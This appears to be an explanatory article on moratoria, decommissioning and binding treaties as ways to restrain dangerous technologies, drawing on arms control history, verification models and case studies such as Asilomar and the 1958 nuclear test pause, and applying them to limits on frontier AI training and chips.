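# Moratoria, decommissionings and hard law as international responses to dangerous technologies

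## What moratoria, decommissionings and hard law are

States that want to limit a dangerous technology can suspend work on it (a moratorium), take apart what already exists (decommissioning), or bind themselves and others by law (hard law). All three have a long record in arms control and environmental policy. The idea of a moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

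Campaigners and officials use these terms loosely, and some treat "moratorium" and "ban" as synonyms. The three instruments differ in what they act on. A moratorium stops an activity that would otherwise go ahead, while a decommissioning removes things that already exist. Hard law creates a standing obligation, which may concern activities, things or both.

### What each instrument acts on

A moratorium suspends an activity, and the suspension is meant to be temporary. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve historical cases and traces the word to Roman law, where an imperial edict could defer a debtor's payment. According to Herzog and Parson, the designers of a moratorium have to decide its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and its termination conditions. It might end on a set date, after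 an outside event, by a vote, or by a combination of these. A relaxation condition is a condition agreed in advance that loosens or ends the restriction once it is met. After the moratorium, the activity may resume freely, resume under new limits, or be permanently banned.

A moratorium can be hard to distinguish from a ban. Herzog and Parson describe the 1991 Madrid Protocol, which forbids mining in Antarctica, as a fifty-year moratorium, but the prohibition does not expire after fifty years. The parties may then hold a review conference, and the ban continues until they agree on rules for mining or a party leaves. Under what Herzog and Parson call a "walk-out" clause, if a proposed amendment to set up a mining regime has not entered into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years later.

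The official reason for a suspension does not always explain it. *Moratoria in international politics* (2011) compares the European Union's moratorium on genetically modified products with the one on commercial whaling. Formally, both postponed a decision until more research was done. The article concludes that, in practice, the European moratorium calmed a political dispute, while the whaling moratorium was a moral condemnation of killing whales. If that is right, a moratorium's stated end condition is weak evidence of when it will end.

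Decommissioning means taking an existing technology out of use and dismantling it. A phase-out does this over years, under a schedule of falling limits, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals. Decommissioning removes physical things such as warheads, factories and stocks, but not the knowledge of how to build them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reviewed four earlier technologies and judged non-physical assets far harder to govern than physical ones. He also counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, of which one, South Africa, voluntarily dismantled its arsenal.

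Hard law consists of legally binding rules, in a treaty between states or in a statute within one. A treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, typically after a set number of states or particular states have ratified it. Soft law, such as declarations, pledges and guidelines, is not legally binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

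The instruments overlap, because a moratorium or a decommissioning can be voluntary or legally binding. The moratoria in the table below come from Herzog and Parson's case histories.

| | Voluntary | By statute or order | By treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. | The US Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992, until at least July 1993. | The United States and Mexico agreed in 2000 to bar drilling for ten years beside their new seabed boundary. |
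| Decommissioning | South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal. | The UN Security Council imposed weapons destruction on Iraq. | The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to destroy their stockpiles. |

Everything in the two right-hand columns is also hard law, but hard law need not be a moratorium or a decommissioning. For example, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it has no end date and did not require anyone to dismantle warheads.

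### How hard a rule is

Abbott and colleagues replace the coarse distinction between binding and non-binding rules with three scales that can vary independently.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. It affects what other states may do after a breach. Under a binding treaty, an injured state can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. Under a non-binding text, it can complain and apply political pressure but has no legal remedy.

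Precision is the degree to which a rule specifies in advance what conduct it requires or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Vague rules can work in domestic law because courts gradually define what they require. International courts and agencies are fewer and have less authority, so each state usually decides for itself what a vague international rule means.

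Delegation is the degree to which states authorize a third party to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It is lowest when the parties simply bargain with each other and highest when a court can make decisions that bind them.

The 1963 test ban scores high on obligation, and Abbott and colleagues call it "quite precise", but it delegates almost no legal authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and also delegated little, but its parties expressly denied it legal force. The two texts therefore differ mainly in obligation. The test ban's withdrawal clause narrows that difference, because it lets a party leave if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Most later arms control agreements copied the clause.

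Lawyers would readily call the test ban hard law. Abbott and colleagues use "hard" more strictly, and on their scales many treaties that lawyers regard as binding are partly soft. The test ban sets exact duties but has no outside judge, which is a common combination. They assign it to the US–Soviet arms control treaties and the original Montreal Protocol, and *Can Legalization Last?* also finds it in the whaling regime and calls it pervasive. In these cases at least, governments accepted detailed limits but kept the power to decide whether anyone had broken them.

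None of the scales measures how strict a rule is or whether states obey it. A binding, precise, court-enforced treaty could set a limit so loose that nobody has to change their behavior. Harder law is also not always better for states. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe the advantages of hard rules but stress that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer ones. A soft text may be the only one states will sign when they disagree about the norm itself or guard their sovereignty closely.

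### Why one state's restraint may not be enough

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain a technology or race for it. The table ranks the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to restrain, A does better by restraining too (4 against 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 against 1). The same is true for B. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state gains by changing course alone. Either both restrain or both race. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing because restraining alone is the worst result for either state. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

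In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so racing against a restrained rival becomes the best outcome. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, and mutual racing is the only stable result. Reassurance will not help, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising the state that races.

Treating the first game's numbers as amounts of value rather than ranks makes it possible to calculate how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better for A when *p* is above one half. If restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, *p* must be above five sixths. Verification, meaning the ways in which parties check that others keep to an agreement, affects *p*. The threshold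 depends partly on breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from leaving or breaking an agreement to having the forbidden capability. A long breakout time gives the other side a chance to notice and respond, so restraining alone does it less harm.

Whether the AI race has this structure is contested. The debate is mostly about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma. It says states have reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But that assumption also makes the race more dangerous, because a system that powerful would give a nuclear-armed rival grounds for a pre-emptive attack and would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The paper concedes that the main difficulty with its argument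 is that a government might accept a risk to all of humanity if it thinks defeat by its rival is more likely.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, their choices depend mostly on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Each pauses whatever the other does if they rate the harm very high, and both race if they rate it low, especially when they are nearly level. In between, some conditions lead to a trust dilemma, while under others the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

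The model shows that a pause can serve a state's own interest, but not that it would now. Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and the 15% is a judgement drawn from expert surveys. The game also leaves out verification, which in practice may decide whether either side will risk pausing first.

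### How developers build and run AI models

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, computers set the weights by repeatedly passing data through the model, measuring its errors and making slight adjustments. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

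Both processes consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total used to build it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. The paper, an advocacy piece with a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes limits on compute to stop dangerous training runs. Such limits are appealing because a figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP is a precise rule in the sense described above, whereas "dangerous model" is not. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and a fixed threshold goes out of date because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept, better algorithms will keep lowering the compute a given capability needs.

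The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that perform vast numbers of these operations in parallel. Developers link thousands of them in data centres for a large training run. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, so their production is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain where controlling a few suppliers means controlling the product. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike weights, which are a computer file.

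Running a trained model takes much less computation than training it. As a rule of thumb, training a model that uses all its weights at every step takes about six operations per weight for each token of data (a token is a word or part of one), while running it takes about two. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Processing 1,000 tokens with the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, one thirty-billionth as much. The total computation used to serve millions of users can exceed that used in training, and models that work through long chains of reasoning use more per answer. Still, somebody who obtains the weights skips training altogether. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a rival could close much of a technological gap at minimal cost by stealing weights. A limit on training is therefore mostly effective before a model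 exists.

### Speed and reversal

The instruments also differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily states can abandon them. In 1976 the Antarctic Treaty states agreed to negotiate rules on mining and adopted a voluntary moratorium in the meantime. They did not adopt the resulting convention until 1988, and it never entered into force because Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, was still not in force twenty years later. Moratoria can start sooner, but they can also end quickly. The nuclear powers that had suspended testing in 1958 dropped their moratoria in 1961.

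| Instrument | Object | Usual legal force | Typical speed | How it can come undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | A future activity, such as testing or training | Often voluntary, sometimes a statute or treaty | Fast if voluntary; if binding, as slow as the law behind it | The term expires, the end condition comes true, or a participant resumes |
| Decommissioning | Existing weapons, plants, stocks or systems | Voluntary, by order or under a treaty | Usually years, since the work is physical | The owner rebuilds from surviving knowledge, or brings out hidden stocks or copies |
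| Hard law | A standing obligation on states, firms or people | Binding by definition | Months to years for a statute; years to decades for a treaty | Legislators repeal or amend it; a treaty party withdraws, usually after notice |

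## Judging whether a technology can be restrained

Some technologies are much easier to limit than others. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which were easy to count. They failed to agree on limits for military aircraft, because factories that built civilian planes could also build bombers. Before choosing between a moratorium, a decommissioning and a treaty, it therefore makes sense to assess whether outsiders can check what a state is doing with the technology, how many actors would have to hold back, and how much they would give up.

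### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Arms control is uncommon. In 2016 states spent about 2.2% of world output on their militaries, largely without agreed limits, although rivals who both held back could often reach the same balance for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see other things too, so someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

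In one model of arms control, state A monitors state B, which might arm. A deal between them must meet two requirements at once. The transparency requirement is that monitoring is good enough to make cheating not worth the risk for B. The security requirement is that monitoring does not reveal so much that A would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal.

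The model expresses the transparency requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the probability that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from a deal, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

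With illustrative values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, A must be able to detect at least 62.5% of attempts if λ is 0.2. If B can arm slightly faster, so that λ is 0.25, the figure rises to about 87%. If inspections become too revealing for B once they catch more than 75% of attempts, a deal is possible when λ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.25. If inspections revealed no secrets, the two states in the model could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

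Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded him and had also hidden the weapons programmes. An independent inspectorate can in theory keep such security information from hostile states by reporting only whether a state is complying. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, so he had little reason to trust one. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

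Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports because it assumes that Washington mainly wanted disarmament, when by their own account it was also trying to remove the regime.

The interwar Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, since battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain objected to them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

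Careful design of inspections can ease the trade-off, however. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. American engineers devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Proposals for monitoring AI chips are likewise meant to prove one fact while hiding the rest.

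### Telling military use from civilian use

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so knowing that a technology is dual-use does little to show whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two properties instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions follow separate development paths, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. States need more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes monitoring more dangerous, because an inspector who looks at one use learns about many others.

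| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various forms of verification | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970: talks or proposals, but no agreements |

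Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". They tested the scheme on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 episodes. Five episodes fell in the dead zone, and only one, biotechnology after 1953, produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral. But they coded the episodes themselves and knew how each had ended.

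Nuclear technology shows why the two properties need separate scores. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot tell its purpose without going in. But inspectors who go in learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. When West German officials discussed inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, and raised no wider military risk.

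A technology can also move between categories. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments reached an agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 US intelligence estimate that stressed differences in the rockets themselves. The satellites improved and the rockets changed within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell from this case how much each contributed.

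They are pessimistic about AI, predicting "insurmountable challenges" for control because military AI systems will look like civilian ones. They infer this from their theory. AI is not among the 24 technologies in their data because the data cover weapons and weapon platforms and exclude components such as microprocessors.

The prediction also applies best to rules that forbid military AI and permit civilian AI. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would not depend on that distinction, but inspectors would have to tell large training runs from other heavy computing, which could also be hard. Such a limit would burden civilian users too.

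### Why some weapons bans held

The ability to verify a limit is of no use if states do not want one. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, surveys attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties. It sorts the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it in practice, whether others can verify compliance, and how many states have to take part.

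A weapon's military value matters most in whether it can be restrained. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states that have them consider them decisive and keep them. Most successful bans have covered weapons that were not especially effective. Chemical weapons are a partial exception, because even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most states have still refrained from using them, partly because they expect retaliation in kind.

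Simple rules have lasted better than complicated ones. In the early twentieth century, states tried to allow submarine warfare and bombing against some targets but not others, and they stopped observing these distinctions in wartime. The US–Soviet treaties had complicated rules, but they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

Rules for new weapons are also hard to write because their drafters have to guess how the technology will develop. The Hague declarations of 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used this gap in the First World War. CNAS suggests describing what a new weapon is meant to do, as the ban on lasers designed to blind people does, and avoiding technical details that may change. An AI rule based on a training-compute threshold would rely on this kind of detail.

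CNAS also found that an agreement's legal status had "little to no bearing" on whether it succeeded. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985, have kept to its export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. If this is right, someone designing an agreement should worry more about reciprocity and verification than about making it legally binding. But a survey of this kind cannot settle the matter, because states may save binding treaties for the disputes where trust is lowest, which would make the treaties look less effective than they are.

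Restraint does not always need an agreement. CNAS counts American and Soviet reluctance to pursue anti-satellite weapons as tacit restraint. Vaynman and Volpe put the same technology in their "dead zone" because three rounds of talks in the 1970s and 1980s failed. Both descriptions can be true, because states can hold back from pursuing a weapon even when they are unable to sign an agreement limiting it.

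CNAS considers a general ban on military AI about as realistic as a promise of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. It sees more hope in limits on particular uses, but these can also be hard to verify, because a missile with AI can look identical to one without it and a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left.

When software makes a weapon dangerous but is hard to inspect, governments can regulate what inspectors can see. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties worked like this, limiting whole classes of missile because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Governments could also restrict computing hardware, whose supply chain has chokepoints. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from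 advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment.

### Technologies that states never built

States and inventors have dropped some technologies without a treaty, so a survey of treaties misses those cases. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. He says the project is unfinished and many of the cases need further analysis.

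*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, gives examples of technologies that were abandoned or delayed. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Some of the delays had nothing to do with danger. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

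The reasons for restraint in these cases include cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and fear of the risks. Maas infers that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they rarely remember weapons that nobody built.

States seem to have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain, and nothing useful could be sold along the way. It also helped when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The difference in sales has grown since then, because developers can now sell each generation of models while they work on the next.

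### Objections to the historical evidence

*Researchers choose cases of restraint already knowing how they ended.* Even 160 well-documented cases would not show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the technologies that states might have restrained but did not. Many of Maas's examples also concern a single country, and one country's decision to stop may have little effect on the technology's progress worldwide.

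Maas answers that the record is also biased in the other direction, since abandoned projects are often secret or forgotten. That is plausible, but it makes the true rate more uncertain rather than higher. Vaynman and Volpe have a better answer, at least for weapons, because they examined every technology that met a stated definition instead of picking examples. Their written coding rules reduce the influence of hindsight but cannot remove it.

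*Some technologies were not worth having.* If states gave up only things that did not work, their restraint is no evidence that they would give up a technology as valuable as frontier AI. CNAS's finding about ineffective weapons supports this objection, as do some of Maas's examples. For instance, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation.

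Maas replies that hindsight can make a technology look less useful than it seemed at the time, because observers tend to assume that a project a state has dropped would never have worked. He admits that states' real motives are often hard to establish. The abandoned nuclear programmes are his strongest evidence, since nobody considers nuclear weapons useless, though some of those governments may have lacked the money or given in to pressure from allies. It seems that states sometimes forgo valuable weapons, but that high military value makes this much less likely.

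*Comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading.* This objection matters because many proposals for AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, consists largely of software, is developed mainly by private companies and changes quickly. There is also no consensus on its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

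Even the most popular comparison, between AI chips and uranium, has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a model's weights, which others can copy.

Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, keeps ambitious proposals under consideration, and can show what to avoid. Her main warning is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead would probably meet the same objection from its rivals.

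Hatz also reports a more direct reply from Baker, who studied nuclear verification. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear agreements if negotiators focus on hardware and develop the necessary methods in advance.

Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for expecting nuclear solutions to work for AI. Her review included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations for AI, so nearly all the writers she reviewed had already decided the comparison was worth making. A cautious reader can use nuclear cases to find out which conditions matter, and then check whether AI meets them.

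### A worked example

The table below scores four technologies from 1 (makes restraint harder) to 3 (makes it easier). "Visibility" means how well outsiders can see an activity and tell whether it is permitted. "Substitutes" means other ways to get the same benefit, and "reversibility" means how fully people can undo the technology once it exists. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are the ozone-depleting chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

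An asterisk marks a score based on a finding by Coe and Vaynman, Vaynman and Volpe, CNAS or Vermeer, though turning the finding into a number still takes judgement. The other scores, including every score for CFCs, are based on judgement alone.

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI training | AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 2*: plants are large, but their purpose is unclear from outside | 2: factories are visible, smuggling less so | 2: large data centres are visible, their workload is not | 1: it can run on modest hardware among other work |
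| Number of actors | 3*: ten states have acquired them | 2: few producers, many users | 3: few companies, mostly American and Chinese | 1: very many operators and users |
| Chokepoints | 3*: enriched uranium or plutonium | 3: chemical plants | 3*: advanced chips | 2: chips again, but fewer and often older ones |
| Substitutes | 1*: nothing else has the same military effect | 3: other chemicals and processes | 2: existing models and narrower systems | 2: human labour and older software, at a cost |
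| Military value | 1*: decisive | 3: slight | 1*: armed forces expect it to be very high | 1*: the same, since this is how they would use AI |
| Reversibility | 2: states can dismantle warheads but not knowledge | 2: production can stop, but released gas persists | 2: a run can stop, but a finished model is hard to recall | 1: copied weights may survive a shutdown |

The totals are 12 for nuclear weapons, 15 for CFCs, 13 for frontier training and 8 for inference. The gap between nuclear weapons and frontier training means little, because changing one score by one point would erase it. Adding up the scores also hides that one serious obstacle can be enough to prevent an agreement. CFCs are the only technology here without a 1, and states agreed to phase them out almost completely. Nuclear weapons score 1 for both substitutes and military value, and states have mostly achieved limits on their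 number and spread rather than abolition.

Frontier training resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs in this respect. Few actors do it and it depends on advanced chips, so a limit is conceivable, but its military value suggests that the leading states would resist giving it up altogether. Inference looks much harder to restrain, since it scores 1 in four of the six rows.

The AI scores could change soon. More efficient algorithms would let more companies train powerful models, which would lower the score for number of actors and weaken the chip chokepoint. Government policy can also raise or lower the scores. CNAS recommends export controls on key parts of the chip supply chain to keep AI controllable, but warns that countries cut off from chips may build their own chip industry.

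## Declaring a moratorium

Moratoria are easy to announce. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty, and in 1974 eleven American scientists halted a class of genetic experiments by publishing a letter. The nuclear pause lasted less than three years and ended in a rush of new tests, while the scientists' pause lasted about seven months and led to safety rules that governed American laboratories for decades. The difference is due partly to circumstances that the designers of a moratorium cannot change and partly to the terms they choose.

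### Terms to settle at the start

Declaring a moratorium starts with defining which work stops. In the 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Other work could continue.

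The definition also determines what people may do to prepare for the end of the pause. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* of December 1959, Eisenhower promised to continue an "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". As part of this program, the Los Alamos laboratory ran about three dozen experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT. People still dispute whether such experiments count as tests.

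The next question is who has the authority to stop the activity. Berg's group had only its professional standing. A funding agency can withhold money, but only from the work it pays for. A treaty body can bind its members if its treaty gives it that power. A state can also make a declaration about its own conduct. Simon Cleobury, in a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes such declarations as politically binding and claims that most states treat them much like legal obligations. The events of 1961 suggest that he overstates how seriously states take them.

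A moratorium also needs an end date or an end condition, and a rule for what happens if the parties cannot agree on either. The American test suspension ran for a year, after which the United States was free to test unless it decided otherwise, so supporters had to keep persuading it not to. The moratorium on commercial whaling continues by default. Catch limits stay at zero until whalers can persuade three quarters of the voting members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to raise them.

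Moratoria often last longer than planned. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They continued the pause for a year because governments needed more time to work out safety and funding rules.

The time a moratorium gains is of little use unless somebody is responsible for working out what comes next, whether that is a scientific review, a set of safety rules or a treaty. It helps to name the responsible body at the start, as Berg's letter did by calling for an international conference and asking the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee.

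Finally, others need a way to detect a breach. The RSIS paper points out that a nuclear explosion would be obvious but secret preparations for one might go unnoticed, and that it is hard to tell whether a state has stopped producing material for bombs. Moratoria rarely come with inspections because they are often unilateral promises.

| Moratorium | What stopped | Who decided | Planned end | Outcome |
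|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Eleven scientists, by public letter | An international conference | Safety rules in 1975 and 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US funding for work on three kinds of virus | The White House | A new federal policy | Case-by-case review from 2017 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Test explosions | Three governments | One year, renewable | Collapse in 1961 |
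| Radioactive waste, 1983 | Dumping at sea | A majority of treaty parties | A scientific review | Binding ban agreed in 1993 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Catches for profit | Three quarters of the votes cast in the IWC | A review by 1990 | Still in place |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Activities that may affect biodiversity | Treaty parties, by consensus | Adequate science and regulation | Still in place, legal force disputed |

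### Pauses that gave way to rules

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that most of it could, if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but that a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out both physical containment, with measures such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which used weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

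The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, modelled on the Asilomar rules. They bound researchers who took NIH money, and the agency relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. No breach of the original pause became known, though nobody was inspecting laboratories. In 1977, the journal *Science* reported that a team in San Francisco had breached the later guidelines by using a piece of DNA before the NIH had approved it.

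Asilomar only partly deserves its reputation as a triumph of scientific self-government. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to apply the same methods to weapons. The pause restrained researchers who cared about their colleagues' opinion, wanted to publish and expected to be back at work within a year, but it could not restrain a military programme.

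The American pause on gain-of-function research relied on federal funding. In this context, "gain-of-function" refers to experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

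The scope was hard to apply because it depended on what results a researcher could "reasonably" anticipate, and experiments are uncertain. The NIH decided case by case, initially halting 21 projects and later letting ten continue, partly because some were needed for vaccine research or disease surveillance. Meanwhile, the NIH paid for a study of risks and benefits, which a federal advisory board used for its 2016 recommendations. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new framework required a panel to review risky proposals before the health department funded them.

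Under that framework, the panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics complained that it worked in secret. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until his officials wrote another policy. Neither pause applied to privately funded work, and the first did not cover research funded by other governments.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

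The nuclear powers had far more at stake, and they first tried to find out whether they could detect cheating. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to study the question. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with a historical introduction, describes their conclusions. A network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the scientists finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same.

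The pause was shaky from the start. All three countries hurried through a last series of tests in September and October. The United States and Britain had committed to the pause only if their monitors detected no Soviet explosions, as Time magazine reported when it took effect. The Soviet Union then tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound but continued the suspension.

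In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their moratorium on nuclear testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did, according to Time. When the extension ran out, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. The three governments were then refraining from tests under separate promises, with no common text or end date. France had made no such promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

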